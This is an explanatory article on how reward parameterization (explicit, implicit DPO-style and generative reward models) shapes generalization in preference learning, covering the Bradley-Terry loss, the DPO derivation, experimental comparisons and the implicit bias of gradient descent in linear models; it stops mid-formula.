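# How reward parameterization shapes the implicit bias of preference learning

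## What does a reward model compute, and how can one language model yield several?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models when they have no rule for checking quality, such as how helpful an answer is, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to many such comparisons and then adjusts a language model so that its responses receive high reward. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model to the comparisons in one step, which also turns the language model itself into a reward model of a different form.

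A reward model's parameterization is the formula by which its trainable parameters produce a reward. Reward models that share the same network, data and loss but differ in parameterization can rank new responses differently. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to explain why this seemingly small difference matters.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

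A training example consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. In the invented example below, the prompt is "My basil has yellow leaves. Should I water it more?", and an annotator has compared the two answers in the middle column. The right-hand column rewords them.

| | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | No, yellow leaves usually mean too much water. | I'd hold off; soggy soil is the likeliest cause. |
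| Rejected | Yes, give it plenty of water every day. | Definitely, soak the pot each morning. |

To get from comparisons to numbers, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a reward $r$ and that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the average, over all training pairs, of

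$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If both responses have the same reward, the loss on that pair is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if the rejected response's reward is higher by 2. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. As the chosen response's reward increases relative to the rejected one's, the loss keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Gradient descent lowers the average loss by changing the parameters in many small steps.

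The assumption of a single underlying reward is strong. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it is not reasonable for data pooled across many raters, but they use it for most of their analysis.

### Three formulas on one network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most of the network, the backbone, turns the tokens so far into a list of $D$ numbers, the hidden representation $\mathbf{h}$. The output layer is the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{U}$, which holds one row of $D$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row with $\mathbf{h}$, entry by entry, and adding up gives that token's score. The softmax function then exponentiates all the scores and divides each by their total, which makes them probabilities. The probability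 of a whole response is the product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_{k} \text{softmax}\big(\mathbf{U}\,\mathbf{h}_{x,y_{<k}}\big)_{y_k},$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the response and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it.

An **explicit reward model** drops the unembedding matrix and puts a single trainable vector $\mathbf{u}$, the linear head, in its place:

$$r(x,y) = \langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y} \rangle.$$

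The reward model uses the network's hidden representation after it has processed the prompt and the entire response. It uses the same $\mathbf{u}$ for every response.

An **implicit reward model** keeps the unembedding matrix and compares two language models, the one in training and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy from before training began:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

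with $\beta$ a fixed positive constant. This reward measures change. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose probability has doubled since the start has a reward of about 0.07, and it makes no difference whether the doubling was from one in ten or from one in a trillion. At the start the two models coincide and every reward is zero. Because the logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, each token of the response contributes its own term, through its own row of $\mathbf{U}$. The reward of the chosen basil answer involves the rows for "No", "yellow" and "leaves" as the actual next tokens, and its paraphrase involves a different set. Swamy and colleagues call such token-by-token rewards "local" and the explicit kind "global".

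A **generative reward model** puts the matter to the language model as a question. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, append "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a problem and a candidate solution, and take as the reward the probability of the next token being "Yes":

$$r(x,y) = \pi(\text{Yes} \mid I[x,y]),$$

where $I[x,y]$ is the prompt and response with the question attached. They do not train it with the Bradley-Terry loss. They use ordinary next-token prediction, raising the probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and of "No" after incorrect ones, and by default they mix in some training on writing correct solutions. In a variant, the model first writes out a step-by-step check of the solution, and the reward is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks. Comparisons between this type and the other two therefore often change the loss, and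 sometimes the amount of computation, along with the formula.

The generative formula goes through the unembedding matrix, which might suggest a kinship with the implicit one. A line of algebra points the other way. The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of "Yes" to "No", so

$$\ln \frac{\pi(\text{Yes} \mid I[x,y])}{\pi(\text{No} \mid I[x,y])} = \langle \mathbf{U}_{\text{Yes}} - \mathbf{U}_{\text{No}},\; \mathbf{h}_{I[x,y]} \rangle.$$

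A generative reward model applies a linear head to one hidden representation and uses the same head for every response, so Razin and colleagues treat it as a variant of the explicit type.

### Where the implicit formula comes from

A log-ratio of probabilities is not an obvious thing to call a reward. The justification is a derivation by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which starts from the second stage of RLHF. There a developer already has a reward function $r$ and looks for a policy, meaning a language model considered as a producer of responses, that maximizes

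$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for differing from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

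This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The sum $Z(x)$, the partition function, runs over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the definition for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

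Substituting this expression into the objective gives $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and the equation for $r$ recovers the reward from it.

One obstacle remains. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since the possible responses are far too many to add up. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. In the difference of rewards it cancels:

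$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference. Replacing $\pi^*$ with a trainable $\pi$ gives the DPO loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to an implicit reward model.

Suppose the two original basil answers were the only possible responses, the reference model gave the good one probability 0.2 and the bad one 0.8, their true rewards were 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 0.2e + 0.8 \approx 1.34$, and the optimal policy gives the good answer a probability of about 0.405 and the bad one about 0.595. The implicit rewards are $\ln(0.405/0.2) \approx 0.70$ and $\ln(0.595/0.8) \approx -0.30$. Both are lower than the true rewards by $\ln Z \approx 0.30$, so their difference is still 1.

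Rafailov and colleagues showed that adding an offset that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences a reward function implies nor its optimal policy. They also proved that the implicit formula can express every reward function up to such an offset, as long as the reference model gives each response a probability above zero. So if implicit reward models rank responses badly, the cause is not a limit on which rankings the formula can express.

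### When the explicit and implicit routes are equivalent

A developer can fit an explicit reward model and then optimize a policy against it, or fit the implicit reward and keep the policy that comes with it. Both methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, though those conditions differ somewhat between proofs.

The derivation above maximizes over all policies. A real language model can't represent all of them, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Swamy and colleagues instead assume that the explicit reward models can express exactly the same set of reward functions as the implicit ones. If the developer optimizes both exactly, the two routes then give the same policy, because the best-fitting function in a set stays the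 same however one writes the set down. When the objective includes a reference model, their proof also requires that the network can express the best policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reach the same conclusion for infinite data when the reward model can express the true reward and the policy model can express the ideal policy. When one of the two models is too limited to do so, they show that the equivalence can fail even with infinite data, and that either route can give the better policy.

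Real preference data are finite, and often small relative to the model. In their chat experiments, Razin and colleagues trained networks of one to eight billion parameters on 2,000 pairs. Many functions fit so few comparisons perfectly. For the basil pair, one function gives a point to any answer that opens with "No", and another gives a point to advice that would save the plant. Both rank the original answers correctly. On the paraphrases, the first function scores both answers the same, while the second still ranks them correctly.

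The loss alone does not determine which of these functions training produces. Once a model ranks all the training pairs correctly, widening every reward difference always lowers the loss further, so no finite parameters minimize it. The exact optimum that the equivalence proofs compare therefore does not exist in this case. The solution that training approaches depends on the path gradient descent takes, which depends on the parameterization. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to favor some well-fitting solutions over others without an explicit penalty. Two parameterizations can express the same functions and still have different implicit biases.

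### Accuracy, margin and two kinds of shift

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half, so an implicit reward model scores exactly 0.5 before training, when all its rewards are zero.

Accuracy ignores how far apart the rewards are, which the reward margin measures. The margin is the absolute difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. Razin and colleagues divide it by the standard deviation of the model's rewards on the same data, because the raw scale is arbitrary (in an implicit model, $\beta$ multiplies every reward). Two models may both rank the good basil answer first, one by two standard deviations and the other by a tenth of one. This difference matters because small margins can slow later reinforcement learning. However,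 a large margin does not show that the model is correct, since a model that confidently prefers the daily soaking also has one.

Test pairs can differ from training pairs in wording, subject or task. In a token-level shift, the responses mean the same kind of thing as before but use different tokens, as in the basil paraphrases or a French translation of the original answers. In a domain shift, the subject or task is new, as when a reward model trained on houseplants and other everyday questions is tested on which of two programs runs correctly. To produce token-level shifts at scale, Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible. They read 40 of the rewrites and found that 39 kept the meaning.

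Whether a test set counts as a domain shift or a token-level shift depends on the training data. The mathematics portion of RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs, is a domain shift for a reward model trained on general chat. Razin and colleagues class it as a token-level shift for a reward model trained on RewardMATH, another set of mathematics preference pairs.

### A good ranking and a good policy

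How well a reward model ranks responses is a separate question from how good the trained policy is. The literature often conflates the two because DPO trains a single network that serves as both reward model and policy. Comparisons of implicit and explicit reward models concern how well each ranks responses, while comparisons of DPO and RLHF concern the resulting policies. The RLHF policy also depends on a further stage of optimization after the explicit reward model is finished.

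The measures differ accordingly. Shi and colleagues define the quality of a policy as the average true reward of its responses minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. This is the same objective as before, with the true reward in place of a learned one, and it does not include accuracy. Swamy and colleagues use best-of-N, which falls between accuracy and policy quality. They draw N responses from a fixed policy, keep the one with the highest learned reward, and judge that response. Best-of-N still tests the ranker, but on responses that a model produces, and only the top of the ranking counts.

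The two questions can have different answers. In the basil example, the difference between the implicit rewards was exactly right, yet the optimal policy gave the bad answer a probability of almost 0.6. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens. Under the optimal policy, the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the sum stays negative, as in the example, where it is $-1.39 + 1 = -0.39$.

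Yang and colleagues conclude from this that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal policy prefers the chosen response in every pair. That seems too strong. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues does not use this condition, since the partition function cancels regardless of which response the policy favors. Given unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a policy free to take any form, minimizing the DPO loss in the basil example gives 0.405 and 0.595, the same values as RLHF with the true reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF produces a policy with the wrong preference in such cases, because that policy best balances reward against the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Their condition is a useful test, for both methods, of whether a correct reward will yield a policy that favors the better answer.

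## Do reward models trained identically end up ranking answers differently?

Yes, explicit and implicit reward models can rank answers differently after identical training, but neither type is always more accurate. In three sets of experiments, researchers trained both types from the same language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on the same preference pairs. The explicit models ranked unseen responses more accurately in most tests. But when models trained on general chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit ones were more accurate by ten percentage points on average.

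### Early comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They ran 35 experiments in five settings, using Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. In three settings, they trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others from different sources. Another setting changed only the prompts, with training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. The last changed only the responses. It kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, but two versions of Llama-3-8B wrote new answers and GPT-4 picked the better one.

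In the three mixed settings, explicit and implicit reward models did about equally well on unseen pairs from their own training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, but the differences were fairly small. Across the five settings, the implicit models' accuracy outside the training distribution was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

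A gap of this size can still matter in practice. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, used a reward model to label its answers to new prompts, and ran DPO again on those labels. Before these extra rounds, the model's answers beat GPT-4's in 10.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, after a correction for length. After two rounds, they won 13.9% with the explicit reward model as labeler and 11.1% with the implicit one. These figures come from a single base model.

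The training in these experiments was not quite identical. Lin and colleagues trained the explicit models for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.000005, and the implicit models for two passes at a fifth of that rate. They chose these settings by a search on UltraFeedback, which is a reasonable way to give each type a fair chance, but some of the gap may still come from the optimizer settings rather than the reward formula. They also left code and reasoning tasks to later work, and the result later reversed on those tasks.

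### Separating the token sum from the reference model

An implicit reward model, unlike an explicit one, sums log-probabilities over tokens and uses a reference model. To separate the effects of these two differences, Swamy and colleagues trained a third kind of reward model, which sums the log-probabilities but has no reference model. They compared this "local" model with a "global" (explicit) one and a standard DPO reward model on choosing between summaries of Reddit posts. Each kind started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model, in sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and was trained for one pass over about 93,000 preference pairs.

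The first measure was validation likelihood, the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to human choices on unseen pairs using the learned rewards. The global models scored highest, the local models second and the DPO models lowest. So the token-by-token sum made the reward model worse, and adding the reference model made it worse again.

However, likelihood depends on the size of the reward differences as well as their sign. A model that ranks every pair correctly but by tiny amounts has a poor likelihood, and $\beta$ directly scales the rewards of the local and DPO models. The second measure, best-of-N, avoids this problem because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which answer has the highest reward. Swamy and colleagues applied it to summaries from either the fine-tuned model or a DPO policy, with GPT-4o as the judge. As N grew, the models fell into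 the same order, with global first, then local, then DPO.

The training settings differed here too, with the global models using ten times the learning rate of the other two and half the batch size, so they took about twice as many steps. Swamy and colleagues report that DPO worked significantly better at the low rate. The comparison between local and DPO models is cleaner because they differed only in the reference model and the value of $\beta$.

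### The same settings for both types

Razin and colleagues removed these differences. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of six instruction-tuned language models: Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion, and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They did this with three random seeds, giving 18 matched pairs. Both types made five passes through the data with the same learning rate and batch size, and training could change every parameter of the network. After training, both ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly and had roughly the same training loss, so a failure to fit the training data can't explain differences on new data.

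They ran the experiment once with 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and once with 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. The seven test sets, of 200 pairs each, were the same both times:

- unseen pairs from UltraFeedback
- three reworded versions of those pairs: one paraphrased, one in French and one in Spanish
- unseen pairs from RewardMATH
- the mathematics and code portions of RewardBench

GPT-4.1 produced the paraphrases and the translations, rewording both responses but not the prompt. Razin and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check all 400 paraphrases, and it flagged nine as possibly changing the meaning. Even when it preserved the meaning, GPT-4.1 may have removed stylistic faults that had counted against clumsy answers, so a good reward model might still lose some accuracy on these sets.

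The table gives accuracy averaged over models and test sets. It includes generative reward models, which Razin and colleagues trained on the same pairs but with the loss that Zhang and colleagues use. Razin and colleagues did not let these models write out any reasoning.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.714 |
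| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.666 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.616 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 | 0.918 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

On unseen chat pairs from the training distribution, the explicit model outperformed its implicit counterpart in all 18 pairings, by almost 11 points on average. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues but not with Lin and colleagues, who found that the two types performed equally well on such data. Training set size does not obviously explain the disagreement, since Swamy and colleagues found a gap with 93,000 pairs and Razin and colleagues found one with 2,000.

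The explicit model also won every pairing on the paraphrases, 89% of pairings on the Spanish versions, and 72% on the French. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models are less robust to token-level shifts. For the chat data, the accuracy figures show only that the implicit models were less accurate both before and after rewording, not that rewording hurt them more. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points for the explicit models and 4.4 for the implicit models, and both types kept about two thirds of their advantage over guessing. Razin and colleagues regard the unseen chat pairs as already close to a token-level shift, since they express familiar kinds of content in new words. That is plausible, but it means the gap between the first two rows can't test whether implicit models are less robust to such shifts.

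Training on RewardMATH produced a far larger difference. Explicit and implicit models both scored about 0.97 on unseen RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 0.988 and the implicit models 0.515, barely above chance. The RewardBench pairs are not rewordings of RewardMATH pairs, so the two datasets may differ in more than their wording. The cleanest evidence on rewording alone is a small experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers, in which implicit models misranked about 98% of the paraphrased pairs.

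Razin and colleagues also varied the training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback. The pattern stayed the same at higher and lower learning rates and values of $\beta$, and when they dropped the reference model from the implicit reward. This last result fits the finding by Swamy and colleagues that a token sum without a reference model still does worse than a linear head.

### Where the implicit models win

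The third row of the table goes against the usual summary of this literature, that implicit reward models generalize worse. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, and they beat the generative models by about the same amount. The averages hide a good deal of variation between test sets:

| Test set | Explicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Explicit, trained on RewardMATH | Implicit, trained on RewardMATH |
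|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 | 0.604 | 0.740 |

About three quarters of the ten-point advantage comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, but the two types tied on RewardMATH, which also tests mathematics. The implicit models had their largest lead on 200 RewardBench pairs after chat training, and their largest deficit on the same pairs after mathematics training. Oddly, they judged these pairs much better after training on chat than on mathematics.

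These scores probably don't measure mathematical judgment. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters averaged 0.988 after 1,000 examples, which suggests that some feature easier to detect than correctness, perhaps format or style, separates good solutions from bad ones in both datasets. If so, the implicit models' 0.737 might also reflect such a feature, one that happened to correlate with correctness. We can't tell from the accuracy figures alone.

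The code results are more consistent. The implicit models were ahead by 8 points after chat training and by 14 after mathematics training, where they won 89% of the pairings. The last row of the first table still shows a near-tie because it averages the code pairs with four sets of chat pairs on which both types did slightly worse than chance.

Each test set has only 200 pairs, so a single accuracy figure has a sampling error of around 3 points. Averaging over 18 models does little to reduce this error, because they all scored the same pairs. The 3-point gap on the French translations could therefore be due to which pairs were sampled, but the gaps of 22 and 47 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs are too large to explain this way.

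Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit models do better under domain shift. According to their theory, implicit models rely more on particular tokens, so they expected explicit models to have no special advantage in this setting. That would predict roughly equal performance, but the implicit models lead by ten points. They suggest that other factors also affect how the two types generalize, and leave the question to future work. Until someone identifies those factors, it is safer to say that implicit reward models do worse on new responses of a familiar kind, at least in chat, than to say that they generalize worse overall.

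### A newer benchmark with less control

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can adapt to what a particular user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in distinct styles, and prompts that each make one of those responses the best choice. In one item, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting legal documents, while a long, chatty explanation suits someone explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

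Zhou and Li tested 24 reward model configurations, including an explicit reward model and a DPO model from Tulu 3, an openly released model family. Both have 8 billion parameters and the same backbone. The explicit model picked the better of two responses 62.7% of the time, and the DPO model 55.4%. They picked the best of all four responses 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The only other DPO model tested, Zephyr-7B, scored slightly lower than Tulu's. The best explicit model, from the Skywork series, reached 70.0% on pairs.

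These results agree with most of the earlier ones, but they are weak evidence about parameterization because Zhou and Li used finished models and did not control what data each had trained on. A reward model would have an advantage on this benchmark, whichever formula it used, if the preferences in its training pairs often depended on which answer had the tone the user asked for. Developers may also stop training at different points, since they usually want a DPO model to write well and a reward model to rank well.

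The spread among the explicit models shows how much such choices can matter. The five built on Llama 3.1 8B have pairwise scores from 62.7% to 68.0%, a range nearly as large as the gap between the two Tulu models. Another explicit model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.0%, no better than guessing and worse than both DPO models.

RMGAP does not extend the comparison to larger models either. Both DPO models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest systems, with 235 and 685 billion parameters, are general language models that Zhou and Li prompted to grade or rank the responses. The benchmark also tests a different skill from the paraphrase tests. In RMGAP, style is the reason one response is better than another, so a reward model that scored responses on content alone would do badly.

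## Why does parameterization decide which solution gradient descent finds?

Gradient descent changes a model's predictions by changing its parameters. The parameterization determines how far each prediction moves when a parameter moves, so gradient descent follows different paths under two parameterizations of the same family of functions. When many functions fit the training data, those paths can end at different solutions.

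Most of the exact results are for linear models, for which we can calculate the solution gradient descent reaches. These models are much simpler than language models, but two weights and one training example are enough to show the mechanism.

### One equation for two weights

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the only training example has the input $(1, 2)$ and the target 2. The model fits it whenever

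$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 2.$$

One equation can't determine two unknowns, so a line of solutions fits perfectly, including $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.4, 0.8)$. This is called underdetermination, and it is normal for a network with more parameters than training examples.

When gradient descent minimizes the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + 2w_2 - 2)^2$ from $w = (0, 0)$, the second weight always moves twice as far as the first, because the gradient is $(w_1 + 2w_2 - 2)$ times the input $(1, 2)$. The weights therefore keep the form $(c, 2c)$ and reach zero loss when $c + 4c = 2$, at $(0.4, 0.8)$. This is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Every other solution adds a nonzero multiple of $(2, -1)$, which is perpendicular to $(0.4, 0.8)$ and so makes the vector longer. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that, for linear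 regression in general, gradient descent ends at the fitting solution nearest to its starting point.

Now write each weight as a difference of two squares, $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and train the $u$'s and $v$'s instead. Every real number is such a difference, so the model can express exactly the same functions as before. If all four parameters start at the same small number $\alpha$, both weights start at zero as before. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyzed this model under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With $g_i$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $w_i$, the chain rule gives

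$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -2u_i g_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = 2v_i g_i, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{dw_i}{dt} = -4(u_i^2 + v_i^2)\, g_i.$$

Training the weights directly would give $dw_i/dt = -g_i$. Under the new formula, each weight has its own learning rate, $4(u_i^2 + v_i^2)$. This rate is tiny while the weight is near zero and rises as the weight grows, so a weight that gets ahead grows faster.

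In the example, the second weight grows faster because its input is twice as large. Solving the equations gives $u_1^2 = \alpha^2 e^{s}$ and $u_2^2 = \alpha^2 e^{2s}$, where $s$ rises from zero during training, while the $v$'s shrink towards zero. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $u_1^2$ grows only 100-fold, to 0.01, while $u_2^2$ grows 10,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 1. The weights end at about $(0.01, 0.995)$, and with a smaller $\alpha$ they end still closer to $(0, 1)$. Of all the solutions, $(0, 1)$ has the smallest sum of absolute values, 1 compared with 1.2 for $(0.4, 0.8)$.

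On the new input $(1, 0)$, the directly trained model predicts 0.4 and the other predicts almost 0. The single training example gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

The general version takes one line. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, describe a parameterization as a map from the trainable parameters $\theta$ to the linear predictor $w$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives $\partial w_i / \partial \theta_j$, gradient flow on $\theta$ moves the predictor by

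$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -JJ^{\top} \nabla_w L.$$

The data and the loss enter through the gradient, and the parameterization enters through $JJ^\top$. For direct training, this matrix is the identity. For the difference of squares, it is diagonal with entries $4(u_i^2+v_i^2)$, which change during training.

### The scale of the starting point

The starting value $\alpha$ has no effect on the initial predictions, which are zero in every case. It does change the result. For the example above, the equations give:

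| $\alpha$ | $w_1$ (also the prediction on $(1,0)$) | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

When $\alpha$ is large, the squares have little effect. The learning rate $4(u_i^2 + v_i^2)$ starts at $8\alpha^2$ for both weights and barely changes during training, so training works like ordinary gradient descent with a different step size. This is the kernel regime, in which the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of its output at the start of training. In the rich regime, where $\alpha$ is small, those derivatives change a great deal during training.

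Woodworth and colleagues worked out what happens in between. Whenever gradient flow fits the data, the solution it reaches is the one that minimizes

$$\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\text{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right).$$

Near zero, $q$ is close to $z^2/4$, so a large $\alpha$ amounts to a penalty on the squares of the weights. For large $z$, $q$ grows almost in proportion to $|z|$, which penalizes their absolute values, even though the loss contains neither penalty.

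The difference can determine whether a model learns anything useful. When only $r$ of $d$ inputs affect the target, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values needs a number of examples proportional to $r \log d$ to predict well, while the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm needs a number proportional to $d$. But the rich regime isn't better for every problem. If the true weights in the example were $(0.4, 0.8)$, the small starting value would have been the wrong choice.

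The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is also hard to reach. Woodworth and colleagues found that a moderately large $\alpha$ is enough to come close to the smallest Euclidean norm, but that coming close to the smallest sum of absolute values can require an exponentially small $\alpha$. This difficulty doesn't show in the two-weight example because one input is twice the other. If the input is $(1, 1.1)$ instead and $\alpha$ stays at $0.01$, the weights end at about $(0.55, 1.31)$. Bringing the first weight down to a hundredth of the second would require an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-11}$. Deeper versions of the model, which use higher powers in place of squares, come close to the smallest sum with less extreme values of $\alpha$.

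### Logistic loss and the max-margin solution

The example used squared error, which has exact minimizers, but the Bradley-Terry loss is a logistic loss and has none once a model ranks every training pair correctly. The weights keep growing instead, so it is more useful to study the direction in which they grow.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered it for linear models. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the training inputs, with signs flipped where necessary so that a correct classifier has $\langle w, x_n\rangle > 0$ for all of them. If such a classifier exists, the data are linearly separable. From any starting point, with a small enough fixed step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

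$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ \langle w, x_n \rangle \geq 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than $\log \log t$. The vector $\hat{w}$ points in the max-margin direction. Among all separating directions of length one, it has the largest distance to the closest training example. Statisticians know it as the hard-margin support vector machine, a method that looks for this direction on purpose.

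The idea of the proof is easiest to see with the loss $e^{-z}$, which the logistic loss resembles when $z$ is large. Each step then adds to $w$ a multiple of

$$\sum_n e^{-\langle w, x_n\rangle}\, x_n.$$

Suppose $w$ has length 10 and points in a direction in which one example has margin 1 and another has margin 2. Their coefficients in this sum are $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-20}$, so the closer example counts about 22,000 times as much. This imbalance grows with $w$ until only the closest examples, the support vectors, have any influence. Their contributions eventually outweigh the starting point, and $w$ becomes a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. Such a separator meets the optimality conditions of the max-margin problem, which has only one solution.

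The logarithm comes from the same formula. If $w = \hat{w}\log t$, a support vector has the coefficient $e^{-\log t} = 1/t$, and steps of size $1/t$ add up to about $\log t$.

The direction converges very slowly. After $t$ steps, its error shrinks like $1/\log t$ for almost all datasets, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million, while the loss falls about a thousandfold. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can still improve a classifier long after it stops making training errors.

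Real training runs stop well before gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction. Five passes through 2,000 preference pairs, as in the chat experiments by Razin and colleagues, come to at most 10,000 steps. Such a run moves toward that direction but may end some distance from it. Vardi cites a result by Ohad Shamir that makes this less worrying. Well before convergence, gradient descent achieves a large margin on most of the training examples, which is enough for good predictions on new data.

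### Depth and factorization

Gunasekar and colleagues studied what happens to the max-margin result when the same linear classifier is written as a product of several layers. If the layers are fully connected, gradient descent still converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction at any depth, at least when the network has a single output. One explanation is that a fully connected first layer can absorb any rotation of the inputs, so the parameterization doesn't favor the original coordinates.

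Convolutional layers do change the result. A convolution slides one filter along the input, and chaining several of them multiplies their frequency components. Each frequency of the final classifier is thus a product of several trainable numbers, much as each weight was a difference of squares above, and large components grow faster than small ones. With $L$ layers, gradient descent favors classifiers for which

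$$\sum_k |\hat{w}_k|^{2/L}$$

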